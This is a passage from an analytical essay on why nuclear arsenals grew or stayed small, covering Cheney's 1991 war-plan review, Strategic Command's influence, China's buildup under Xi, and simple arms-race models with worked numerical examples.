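Kaplan reports that Miller's team and the Joint Staff reviewed every weapon and target, and found that the arsenal could be cut from roughly 12,000 weapons to 5,888 without changing the plan's broad aims. The starting figure is sound, since the Los Angeles Times also reported about 12,000 weapons, for some 8,500 targets. GAO's figures add up to 13,326, but GAO counted the weapons that missiles and bombers could carry rather than those they were carrying.

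The figure of 5,888 is based on Kaplan's interviews. It is suspiciously close to the 6,000-warhead limit in START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed two months after the review ended. The treaty counted a bomber as one weapon however many bombs or short-range missiles it carried, so a country could own thousands more than 6,000 and still comply. If the 5,888 followed the treaty's counting rules, the real reduction was much smaller than half. But Kaplan compares it with a count of actual weapons, which suggests that the 5,888 also referred to actual weapons.

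The closeness of the two numbers also raises the question of whether Miller's team had a number in mind, just as McNamara may have chosen a standard to fit the missiles he was already buying. In 1989 an official had explained that President Bush could not drop targets from the war plan because conservatives would accuse him of cutting requirements to fit the treaty. Cheney valued the review partly because it gave American negotiators something to trade away.

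Kaplan clearly misstates the START limits. He writes that the Pentagon later reduced its figure to about 2,200, and that START set 2,200 as the maximum for each country. The figures for the 1990s below come from GAO, the Los Angeles Times and *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001), a study of declassified U.S. Strategic Command documents.

| Agreement | Limit on long-range warheads |
|---|---|
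| START I, signed in 1991 | 6,000 by the treaty's rules, about 8,500 to 9,500 in practice |
| START II, signed in 1993, never in force | 3,500 |
| START III, a framework agreed in 1997 but never a treaty | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moscow Treaty, signed in 2002 | 1,700–2,200 |
| New START, signed in 2010 | 1,550 |

The number 2,200 matches the upper limit of the Moscow Treaty, signed almost ten years after Cheney left the Pentagon. Kaplan may have conflated several agreements. The error does not discredit what his interviewees told him about Omaha, but it is a reason to treat his other figures as approximate.

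### How much of the drop was slack

The team partly changed the goal, so the halving of warhead requirements does not show that half the arsenal was surplus.

The president's instructions stayed the same; officials told GAO that Bush had reaffirmed Reagan's 1981 directive soon after taking office. But GAO also learned that the review, which took account of events in Eastern Europe, had led to significant changes in the guidance used to write the plan. The goal therefore changed below the presidential level. Officers in Omaha worked from this more detailed guidance, so they could have followed their old orders exactly and still produced a plan that failed the review.

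Press reports allow a rough estimate of what caused the reduction. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reviews Its Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Plans* reported that the Pentagon had cut the number of targets by more than a third since the fall of the Berlin Wall. About 10 per cent disappeared because Soviet troops left Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, collapsed. The rest were removed because officials interpreted the president's guidance more realistically and began to count effects of nuclear explosions other than blast, such as fallout.

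If every target took the same number of weapons and the cut was exactly a third, the loss of targets in Eastern Europe would account for about 1,200 of the 6,112 weapons removed. The new interpretation and the wider count of effects would account for another 2,800. The other 2,100 or so would have been removed because the planners assigned fewer weapons to each remaining target.

| Reason for the reduction | Weapons removed (rough estimate) |
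|---|---|
| Targets that disappeared in Eastern Europe | 1,200 |
| Guidance read more narrowly, and wider effects counted | 2,800 |
| Fewer weapons for each remaining target | 2,100 |

The 1,200 were certainly not slack, because the world had changed. Kaplan says the East European targets were removed after the drop to 5,888, which would reduce this part of the estimate to zero. But the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the current war plan already excluded those targets.

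The other 4,900 weapons are harder to classify. Counting fallout and removing overlap between categories correct the method without changing the goal. A narrower reading of the guidance might correct planners who had stretched it, or it might be a new policy presented as the old one. The reduction in weapons per target came partly from no longer aiming four or more weapons at especially valuable sites, and partly from lowering damage standards that the reviewers thought unnecessarily high. Lowering those standards changed the goal, though only in the detailed guidance.

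At most, then, about 40 per cent of the 12,000 weapons exceeded what the old goals required, and the true share was probably much lower. Even that excess would not prove self-interest, since elected leaders had approved the weapons.

The broad objectives allowed a wide range of warhead numbers. In 2012 GAO looked again and found that the fundamental objectives of American deterrence had stayed largely the same since 1991, although the stockpile and the number of targets had changed. If the same objectives can justify both 12,000 weapons and a small fraction of that, most of the requirement must come from the detailed standards used to apply them, and from whoever writes those standards.

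### How Strategic Command shaped later cuts

In June 1992, U.S. Strategic Command replaced SAC and took over planning for the Navy's missiles as well. Kristensen finds that over the next few years the new command regained much of the influence SAC had lost in Cheney's review.

The Phoenix Study, SAC's last major study of its forces, was completed in September 1991 and set out rules of thumb for calculating how many weapons a list of targets required. One rule allowed 20 warheads for every eight aim points, because some warheads would fail to arrive. Under this rule, the 3,500 warheads of START II could cover 1,400 aim points. SAC had derived the rules from its records of more than 40 years of targeting, so the habits that Miller had criticized helped to set the standard for judging future cuts.

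In November 1992 Strategic Command briefed Cheney and Powell on the force it preferred. The following year it compared nine possible forces in a study called Sun City. Option 1 was the force it already preferred, and the study penalized every other force for lacking any capability that Option 1 had. This scoring made it very hard for a smaller force to rank first, and Sun City concluded that Option 1 was best.

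Kristensen argues that this preferred force became the basis for START II and for the Clinton administration's 1994 review of nuclear policy. He overstates the command's influence on the treaty's limit, because Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had already agreed in June 1992 on a ceiling of 3,000 to 3,500 warheads. The command had more say over which missiles, submarines and bombers would make up the total. Its influence on START III is easier to see. In September 1996 it advised against going below 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, and six months later Clinton and Yeltsin chose that range in Helsinki. Kristensen does not claim that the command dictated policy or was the only influence.

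The 1994 review was a second attempt to do what Cheney had done, and it achieved much less. Strategic Command contributed at nearly every step, whereas in Cheney's review outsiders had examined SAC's work. A Brookings study of the 1994 review found that rival agencies competed to keep their traditional missions, and that officials mostly ratified existing policy to avoid a fight. Cheney thought he had succeeded partly because Powell supported him, and partly because the end of the Cold War made it hard to oppose examining such basic questions.

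The Pentagon had asked for Strategic Command's analysis, and the command's requirements followed from guidance that presidents had left in place. As late as December 1996, the command was working from instructions dating back to Reagan's 1981 directive. Clinton's 1997 guidance reportedly dropped the demand that planners prepare to fight and win a long nuclear war. Until then, a command that insisted on forces for such a war was following its written orders as well as protecting its own forces.

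### The choice General Kehler left to civilians

President Obama ordered a similar review in 2010, after signing New START. Kaplan reports that Pentagon and White House officials met with General Robert Kehler, the head of Strategic Command, every couple of weeks for four months. Jim Miller, a Pentagon civilian unrelated to Franklin Miller, led the officials. They went through the targets category by category and asked whether the command needed to hit every target and whether fewer weapons would be enough.

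Kehler explained that he would need two warheads for a target if the plan required a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, but only one if 75 per cent was acceptable. He said the decision was up to the civilians.

His figures imply that a single warhead had at least a 75 per cent chance of success, but less than 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the higher standard would require another 1,000 warheads for every 1,000 targets and destroy about 190 more of them. Whether that justifies the extra warheads depends on the purpose of the attack, and a general has no special authority to decide that. Civilians could have seen the same calculation in 1960, when the first SIOP applied similar standards, but nobody presented it to Eisenhower so simply.

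Jim Miller concluded that the United States could safely cut its warheads from 1,550 to about 1,000, and Kehler agreed. Miller said that in a war "the rubble would bounce one less time", and thought that even 1,000 warheads left a lot of overkill.

Kehler and the Joint Chiefs would not publicly support the cut unless Russia made the same one in a new treaty. Obama accepted this condition, although he believed the United States would be secure with a third fewer weapons whatever Russia did. He wanted to keep something to bargain with, and he knew Congress would not support a unilateral cut.

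Lack of information cannot explain why the limit stayed at 1,550, since the president knew what a smaller force could do and the responsible general had agreed that it would be enough. The outcome supports the argument of Hunt Friend and Weiner (2022), who studied disputes over nuclear forces, cyber operations and special forces. They found that civilians often defer to the military even when they have their own knowledge and analysis, and concluded that deference is a choice. Kehler had been open about the numbers, but he and the Chiefs could still make a cut politically difficult by withholding their support.

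## China's small arsenal and its later expansion

China exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 but built few over the next two decades. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, put the arsenal at about 75 warheads a decade after the test and perhaps 151 in 1985, roughly half as many as Britain or France. The United States had about 150 times as many as China. Yet China had a huge army, its own arms industry and a hostile Soviet Union on its border. If the interests of soldiers and weapons makers were enough to produce a large arsenal, China should have had one.

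China's arsenal later began to grow quickly under a leader who talked about nuclear weapons differently from Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Researchers can therefore compare China before and during the expansion, as well as comparing it with the superpowers.

### What Mao and Deng asked for

Mao wanted nuclear weapons to stop other countries from attacking or bullying China with theirs, and he did not plan to fight with his own. A few months after the first test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow, "To have a few is just fine." Hui Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that Mao had told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Deng told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop developing the weapons once it could counterattack.

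Fravel and Medeiros call this aim assured retaliation: a few weapons would survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return. It resembles McNamara's assured destruction, but Chinese leaders never specified how much damage was needed, and seem to have thought that much less would be enough. Unlike damage limitation, their aim also had a stopping point. Hui Zhang writes that Chinese leaders judged the force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and that China then stopped building and stopped producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs.

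Even a modest aim can require a fair number of weapons. Mao reportedly said in 1967 that six atomic bombs would keep his cities safe. In a hypothetical case where a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of his force and half of the surviving weapons failed, he would have needed 120 bombs for six to reach their targets.

The actual force was probably too vulnerable to meet even this aim with confidence. Most of the missiles were kept in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fuel them before launch. China had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington until the early 1980s, and reportedly had only four of that type a decade later. Its one missile submarine had not made a single deterrent patrol by the mid-1990s. Planners at US Strategic Air Command would have considered this a severe shortage. China arguably built less than its own goal required, which is hard to explain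 either by loyal service to that goal or by institutional self-interest.

Part of the reason may be that nobody had worked out what the goal required. The most detailed statement Fravel and Medeiros found came from General Zhang Aiping, later the defence minister, who said in 1981 that surviving an attack and launching quickly mattered more than matching the enemy's numbers. Eisenhower's instructions were also loose, but Mao and Deng had made clear that they wanted few weapons.

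### Why the arsenal stayed small

The political scientist Jeffrey Lewis argued in 2007 that Chinese leaders thought deterrence was easy and required only a few weapons. Fravel and Medeiros agree that the leaders' beliefs were decisive, but object that Lewis inferred those beliefs from the small size of the force. This objection is especially important here because if we infer a government's goals from its arsenal, the arsenal will always appear to follow from them.

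Fravel and Medeiros relied instead on speeches, memoirs and military textbooks. This is better evidence, but many of the remarks they quote were addressed to foreign visitors, and the leaders of a weak country had good reason to tell foreigners that they wanted only a few bombs. Some statements were internal, however. In 1978 Deng set "few but capable" as the guideline for future strategic weapons, and in 1986 Zhang Aiping told the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, that China could now strike back even though its weapons were few and of poor quality.

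Poverty is the most obvious rival explanation. Deng told missile industry officials in 1975, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." But Fravel and Medeiros point out that the same approach continued after the early 1980s, when China had more money and expertise. China also had enough fissile material for a larger arsenal than it built. Poverty may still have mattered after that, because spending on warheads would have taken money from other programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, Deng's successor Jiang Zemin chose to spend on conventional forces.

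Technical limits clearly slowed the early missile programme. They explain less of the restraint of the 1990s and 2000s, because Hui Zhang finds that the current expansion uses warhead designs China had completed by 1996. China could have made more of those warheads 20 years earlier, although it would have had fewer modern missiles to carry them.

Political turmoil better explains why China had no detailed war plans than why it had so few bombs. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies within the party and state, the army's main research academy lost 70 per cent of its authorised staff. The Second Artillery, China's missile force, did not open a headquarters research office until 1978. It produced its first systematic study of nuclear operations in the mid-1980s, but the arsenal stayed small for another three decades.

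Of the explanations for China's small arsenal, the exclusion of military strategists causes the most trouble for this comparison. Weapons scientists turned Mao's and Deng's remarks into procurement plans, and the officers who would have fought a war had little say. The Second Artillery looked after the missiles but did not set requirements. Its officers may have wanted a bigger force as much as SAC's did, but they had no way to ask for it.

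However, the scientists did have influence, and most formally belonged to the army. They were interpreting an undefined goal in such secrecy that few people could have challenged them. They could have used this freedom to argue for a much larger arsenal but apparently did not, perhaps because a new design brought them more prestige than a hundred copies of an old one. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, the officers did propose tactical nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. China seems to have developed some low-yield weapons but never put them into service.

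### How large the expansion is

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to Hui Zhang. It now has about 620, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same number for January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. Kristensen and Korda (2026) also wrote that estimate, in *World nuclear forces*, so the two figures should count as one.

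The Pentagon's latest report put China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues could reach a total above 600 from the forces they could see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. Without those warheads, the count would be nearer 460. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos, but the researchers found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

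Since March 2020 China has been building 320 missile silos in three desert fields and another 30 elsewhere for an older type of missile. According to Kristensen and Korda, it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It still keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add about 95 a year from the start of 2026. That is close to the rate implied by the Pentagon's figures for 2020 to 2024, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the earlier growth rate. The Pentagon has stopped repeating a forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would be less than half the current American stockpile.

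American forecasts of Chinese forces have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official American statements can reflect institutional bias and worst-case thinking, as the missile gap estimates did. However, China's current build-up is undoubtedly large.

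### Whether Xi ordered it, and why

Xi Jinping met the generals of the missile force 19 days after becoming China's leader in 2012. He called the force a "pillar of our status as a great power" and told them to prepare for military intervention by a powerful enemy, according to an internal summary that The New York Times verified (The Japan Times, 2024). Tong Zhao traced Xi's later instructions in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

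| Date | Xi's instruction or decision |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Told missile force officers to build a "powerful" strategic missile force |
| December 2015 | Made the Second Artillery a full service, the Rocket Force, and told it to strengthen its "strategic counterbalance" |
| 2016 | Told the Rocket Force to "expedite the pace of development" |
| 2018 | Told naval officials that sea-based nuclear forces had to "massively develop" |
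| March 2021 | Told military delegates to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrent systems |
| October 2022 | Promised a party congress a "powerful" strategic deterrent system |

Most of these instructions came before the silos. The party's five-year plan already called for strategic deterrent systems, but in 2021 Xi himself added the word "accelerate", which was in neither the 2020 proposal nor the final outline, so he was apparently asking for more than his officials had written down.

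Hui Zhang and Tong Zhao disagree about what Xi wanted. In Zhang's account, China kept its old standard of reliable retaliation but applied it to a different adversary. It had built its force against the Soviet Union and had almost no ability to hit the United States. After 2011, its leaders began to see the United States as the main threat. They worried that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and missile defences could stop the rest. They decided the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016.

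The invented figures used earlier for Mao show how much difference this could make. If an attack left 5 per cent of the force instead of 10, and defences shot down half of the missiles that worked, China would need 480 weapons instead of 120 to get six bombs through, an arsenal four times as large for the same goal. Deng had allowed for something like this in 1981 when he said, "We will have more if they have more."

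Zhao thinks the purpose was broader and more political. In his view, Xi decided early on to build up strategic forces, before relations with the United States had deteriorated badly, and was not mainly responding to a specific military threat. Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise and thought an impressive arsenal would make it more cautious. He also urges officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case. An officer who planned on that basis would be obeying him, as American planners were under McNamara.

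If the expansion serves a political purpose, it has no obvious stopping point, because nobody can calculate how many warheads would impress Washington enough. Zhang's account, in which China needs enough missiles for some to survive an attack, does imply a limit, though that limit changes whenever the United States improves its weapons. The vulnerability of the old force makes his account plausible, but it doesn't easily explain Xi's talk of great-power status. Both motives probably played a part, and both accounts attribute the decision to the top leadership.

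Neither account reveals what the generals had asked for. Historians could trace SAC's influence on Eisenhower's guidance only after the documents became public, and no comparable Chinese records are available. Some of what Zhao knows about Xi's early private remarks comes from a 2014 article by Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's own command college, who had an interest in presenting Xi as a strong supporter of missiles.

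### The Rocket Force purges

In July 2023, after a corruption investigation, Xi's government replaced the commander and political commissar of the Rocket Force with a naval officer and an air force officer. It also removed several other senior officers. In October it removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, whose job would have included approving purchases of nuclear weapons. The campaign grew into the biggest military purge in half a century, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026).

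American intelligence officials concluded by early 2024 that some of the new silos had lids that would not open properly for a launch. Satellite images offer some support. In April and May 2024 Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, which they think concealed repairs. If so, people in the Rocket Force or its suppliers had delivered defective work on one of the country's most important military projects, and Xi had not found out in time to stop it. This would be agency slack even though Xi can dismiss any general he likes, because he can't use that power to prevent defects he doesn't know about.

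But faulty lids are not evidence of pressure to build more silos. A procurement officer who takes 5 per cent of each contract would earn twice as much from 200 silos as from 100, so he has a motive to exaggerate the requirement. He could earn just as much from 100 silos by taking 10 per cent and accepting worse lids, without having to persuade anyone that the country needs more. The second kind of theft leaves China with fewer working weapons than it paid for. It could enlarge the arsenal only if leaders ordered extra missiles to make up for those they no longer trusted.

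The public accusations mostly concern misconduct of this kind, or politics. In August 2026 the Taiwanese news site SETN reported that the military was asking the public for tips about Rocket Force procurement of goods, services, construction and medical supplies (*中共火箭軍再成反腐箭靶*). In September the party expelled two top generals, alleging disloyalty as well as corruption (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). A leader can use a corruption charge as a pretext to remove a rival, so even the charges of theft may be unreliable. No public evidence from China resembles the Soviet testimony about factory directors who pressed the state to take missiles it did not need.

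The purge provides a rough test. If the removed officers had been driving the expansion for their own benefit, the expansion should have slowed once they were gone. The Pentagon reported slower warhead production through 2024, but it still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Silo repairs or disruption in the Rocket Force could just as easily have caused the slowdown.

### What the Chinese case can settle

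China had a large army and an arms industry but kept its nuclear arsenal small for five decades, so institutional self-interest does not lead every such state to build far more weapons than its leaders want. Self-interest could still explain build-ups in states where the military has enough access to press for weapons, as the American services did and China's missile officers under Mao could not.

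Comparing China across periods holds more constant, since the same party ruled throughout. It also weakens the idea that excluding strategists was enough to keep the arsenal small. *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus, 2025) describes a strategic community that has shrunk and become more politicised under Xi. Both Mao and Xi left little room for independent voices, yet the arsenal stayed small under Mao and grew quickly under Xi.

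Several things changed at about the same time. China became much richer and came to see the United States as its main adversary. Xi also made the missile force a full service in December 2015, during reforms in which, according to Hui Zhang, leaders decided how large the expansion would be. Because the leader's aims and the standing of the officers who stood to benefit rose together, we cannot separate their effects from this case alone.

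Explanations based on leaders' beliefs also produced poor forecasts. In the Belfer Center's 2015 *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and another colleague, Fiona Cunningham, predicted that China would keep its old approach and expand its arsenal only modestly. Xi was then replacing that approach, or at least deciding that it required many more weapons. The record of Xi's instructions makes it likely that the expansion followed his wishes, but it does not show how he formed them or who helped persuade him.

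## Whether perfectly obedient military establishments would still race

In a perfectly obedient military establishment, every officer would report honestly, every factory would make only what the leaders ordered, and nobody would care about the size of a budget. Whether American and Soviet establishments like this would still race depends mostly on the goals their leaders give them. China's arsenal, for example, stayed small for decades largely because its leaders asked for so little. If both superpowers want only to be able to retaliate, their forces can stop growing at a moderate size, but there may be no stopping point if either wants to be able to destroy the other's weapons.

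### How two peaceful countries can race

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even if none of them is aggressive. No world government can enforce a promise of peace, and a friendly neighbour may have different leaders in ten years, so each state arms as a precaution and alarms the others.

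Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and that Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He concluded that Britain should build and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would. An officer could give this advice without any stake in railways, and a Russian officer who reasoned the same way would have produced a race.

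Jervis also explained when such a race would end. Suppose one side spends a dollar on forces that could attack. If the other can restore its security for less than a dollar, and the first side's reply is smaller still, the increases shrink until they stop. If each side must spend more than the other just did to restore its security, the increases grow. Kent applied much the same test when he compared the cost of limiting damage with the cost of Soviet missiles.

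Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had begun to put a similar idea into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* and *h* represent its grievances. The two countries settle at a steady level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the burdens outweigh the reactions. Otherwise their arms can grow without limit. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

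In Richardson's model, even two contented countries can race if they react strongly and already have enough weapons to frighten each other. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a mathematics lecture on his work, Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness. He tested the model on France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increases against total spending, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

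There were only four points, however. More generally, Smith points out that arms can grow exponentially because two countries react to each other, or because each has an arms industry that pushes for more regardless of what the other does. The spending figures could look the same in both cases. Statistical studies since Richardson have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern apparently broke down around the time both went nuclear.

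### Two loyal sides with single-warhead missiles

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the goal. It uses reaction curves, which give one side's best number of weapons for each number the other might have. Intriligator (1964) studied arms races this way in *Some simple models of arms races*.

The United States has *x* missiles and the Soviet Union has *y*. Each missile carries one warhead and sits in a silo, and destroying one takes two attacking missiles. McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, described forces like these, in which an attacker uses up more than one missile for each it destroys, and thought they gave both sides a reason not to strike first.

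Suppose the president wants 200 missiles to survive an all-out attack. The Soviet Union can destroy *y*/2, so the United States needs

*x* = 200 + *y*/2.

Soviet leaders have the same goal, so their planners use the same rule. If both sides start with nothing and keep responding to each other, their forces grow from 200 to 300, 350 and 375, and settle at 400. This is a race of a kind, but it ends there because an attack with all 400 missiles would destroy 200 and leave 200, so neither side needs more. Each has built twice as many as it would have needed against a rival with no missiles.

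The extra missiles also make both sides safer. If each had 100, only 50 would survive an attack. For related reasons, Intriligator and the economist Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarmament to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their work, objects that this conclusion depends on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack and when the threat of retaliation would deter it.

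Now suppose the president wants to be able to destroy every Soviet missile and still have 200 left. The rule becomes

*x* = 200 + 2*y*.

If Soviet leaders want the same thing, the forces grow from 200 missiles to 600, 1,400, 3,000 and 6,200. They never level off, because each side needs more than twice as many as the other, and the two sides cannot both have that. Honest planners on both sides would keep correctly reporting a shortage.

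Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, called a situation like this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides might be willing to give up any chance of expansion in return for safety, but what each needs to feel safe makes that bargain impossible. Better communication would not help, because neither side has misunderstood the other.

The race continues even if only one government wants to destroy the other's force. Suppose the United States wants this, while the Soviet Union wants only to have 200 missiles left to retaliate with after an attack. If the Soviet Union starts with 200 missiles, the United States needs 600. The Soviet Union then needs 500, the United States 1,200, the Soviet Union 800 and the United States 1,800. Each round adds 600 American missiles and 300 Soviet ones. Americans would see the Soviet Union keep building, even though its leaders wanted only to be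 able to retaliate.

### What caution and padding add

Worst-case planning changes these results even if everyone is honest. If each side overestimates the other's force by half, the retaliatory rule becomes *x* = 200 + 0.75*y*, and both settle at 800. Each then believes that its rival has 1,200 missiles, enough to destroy 600 of its own 800 and leave 200. In fact 400 would survive, twice as many as the leaders asked for. If each side doubles its estimate, the rule becomes *x* = 200 + *y*, and both add 200 missiles every round indefinitely.

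How analysts add a margin for caution matters as well as how large it is. If they always add 100 missiles for sites they may have missed, instead of adding a percentage, both sides settle at 500. A fixed allowance raises the level at which they stop building but can't make the build-up endless. The planners in this example never correct their estimates. The actual missile gap forecasts were wrong by far more than a factor of two, but they did not lead to endless building, partly because satellite photographs corrected them within about a year.

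McGuire expected both superpowers to make this kind of error, because military prudence leads each to overrate the damage the enemy could do and underrate its own power. He thought sharing information could leave both better off. In the example, if the two governments exchanged numbers honestly, each would cut its force from 800 to 400 without changing its goal.

Slack has a similar effect. Suppose both sides estimate each other correctly, but each military inflates its requirement by half to get a larger budget. The rule becomes *x* = 1.5 × (200 + *y*/2), and each side ends up with 1,200 missiles instead of 400.

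| What the planners do | Rule | Where both sides settle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 200 survivors | *x* = 200 + 0.5*y* | 400 |
| The same, but overestimate the rival by half | *x* = 200 + 0.75*y* | 800 |
| The same, but pad the requirement by half | *x* = 300 + 0.75*y* | 1,200 |
| The same, but overestimate and pad by half | *x* = 300 + 1.125*y* | Nowhere |
| The same, but double the estimate of the rival | *x* = 200 + *y* | Nowhere |
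| Destroy the rival's whole force and keep 200 | *x* = 200 + 2*y* | Nowhere |

An arms race still has a stopping point with a modest amount of either caution or slack, but not with modest amounts of both. It is therefore hard to dismiss either one as minor just because it would do limited harm alone.

When one military pads its requirement, an honest rival also buys more missiles. If only the American military pads, the United States settles at 720 missiles and the Soviet Union at 560. Soviet planners have then bought 160 more than they would have needed against an honest opponent, although an auditor would find nothing wrong with their work.

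### Why the blame cannot be divided

In the example, the question of what share of the arsenals came from slack and what share from rivalry has no single answer. The next table shows how many missiles one side builds under four conditions.

| | Rival has no missiles | Rival has the same rule and responds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requirement | 200 | 400 |
| Requirement padded by half | 300 | 1,200 |

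Compared with the 200 missiles in the first cell, slack alone adds 100 and rivalry alone adds 200, but the two together add 1,000. Removing the slack from the full force of 1,200 cuts it by 800, while removing the rivalry instead cuts it by 900. These "shares" add up to 1,700, more than the whole force. The effects compound because each missile that slack adds on one side becomes a real threat that the other side must answer, and the other side then pads its answer.

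Cheney's review of the American war plan illustrates the difficulty. His team could estimate how many weapons the United States needed against the Soviet force of 1991, but not how much smaller that force might have been if the Americans had never built the excess. A review of this kind can therefore understate how much slack contributed to the build-up over several decades.

That argument works only if the rival responds. If the Soviet force had stayed at 400 whatever the Americans did, padding would have raised the American force from 400 to 600, not to 1,200. Hines's finding that Soviet production responded little to American actions would weaken the multiplying effect considerably. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) goes further, arguing that the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts the idea of a race in which American actions drove Soviet ones. The historian Francis Gavin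 is more cautious in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*. He lists the claim that the security dilemma drove the arms race among ideas that scholars take for granted and ought to re-examine, but he does not call it wrong.

### Where the example misleads

The most important simplification is the assumption that the missiles are in silos. If the United States keeps its 200 retaliatory missiles at sea in submarines that nobody can find, it needs 200 no matter how many missiles the Soviet Union builds, and a loyal establishment has no reason to race. This was the core of the Navy's case for Polaris. But if the Soviet Union learns to track the submarines, the number of missiles the United States needs depends on Soviet forces again.

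Missiles with several warheads have the opposite effect. If each missile carries four warheads, and two warheads can destroy a silo, one missile can destroy two silos. Even governments that want only to retaliate then have no point at which to stop building, as long as their missiles stay in silos. McGuire warned in 1967 that such missiles had a potential for "disastrous instability", though his concern was the temptation to strike first, not the size of the forces. The Air Force accepted McNamara's ceiling of 1,000 Minutemen in return for missiles of this type. That bargain limited the number of missiles but made each side's missiles more threatening to the other's.

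A third nuclear power can also keep a race from ever stopping. Smith notes that in Richardson's model, three countries can be unstable together even if each pair is stable. In the missile example, a country that fears a joint attack by two rivals with *y* and *z* missiles needs 200 + (*y* + *z*)/2. If all three plan this way, each adds 200 missiles every round indefinitely, although any two of them alone would have stopped at 400 each.

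The example also leaves out budgets, which are one reason the arsenals did stop growing. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) presents a more realistic model in which political leaders tell the military how much to value missiles and casualties on each side at the end of a war. The military then works out the best way to fight, assuming the enemy will respond in the most damaging way. Although these officers are perfectly obedient and plan for the worst, the race still has a finite stopping point, because the leaders also value civilian consumption and each extra missile eventually adds less security than the one before. Brito and Intriligator warn, however, that two countries may fail to settle at that point if each builds against a projection of the other's future force, as American analysts did during the missile gap.

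Their worst case concerns how the enemy would fight, and it does not make planners exaggerate how many missiles the enemy has. In the simpler example, that exaggeration is why the race has no stopping point.

Unlike the planners in the example, Chinese leaders apparently did not demand certainty that enough of their missiles would survive an attack. If those missiles had been as hard to destroy as ones in silos, and the United States had aimed only 400 missiles at them, China would have needed 206 to be sure of keeping the six that Mao reportedly wanted. Its actual arsenal in 1985 was smaller than that and far more vulnerable. Chinese leaders relied on an attacker's doubt about whether it could destroy every missile, so they had far less reason to match each increase in the American force.

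Finally, the example assumes that both governments mainly want to be safe. Jervis doubts that this was true of Stalin, who took opportunities to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea and needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. If a rival is greedy, restraint may invite pressure. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to build military advantages and show resolve, but that an insecure state is harder to deal with because of the security dilemma. Loyal officers cannot tell which kind of rival they face by counting its missiles, since the same 400 can serve either expansion or defense.

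### Whether destroying enemy weapons was a reasonable goal

If the goal largely determines whether loyal establishments would stop, much depends on whether the superpowers' leaders had good reason to pursue damage limitation. The nuclear revolution school, whose leading scholars included Jervis, Charles Glaser and Kenneth Waltz, held that they did not.

They argue that a few hydrogen bombs that survive an attack can destroy the attacker's largest cities. No leader can be certain of destroying every enemy weapon, and missing a handful would be so disastrous that even a small chance of it should deter an attack. A modest force that can survive an attack is therefore enough, and a larger force aimed at enemy weapons only alarms the other side. Murphy quotes Glaser's view from the late Cold War that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted to try destroying the enemy's weapons. The Soviet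 Union could afford a very large number of weapons, and the United States had relatively few large cities to lose.
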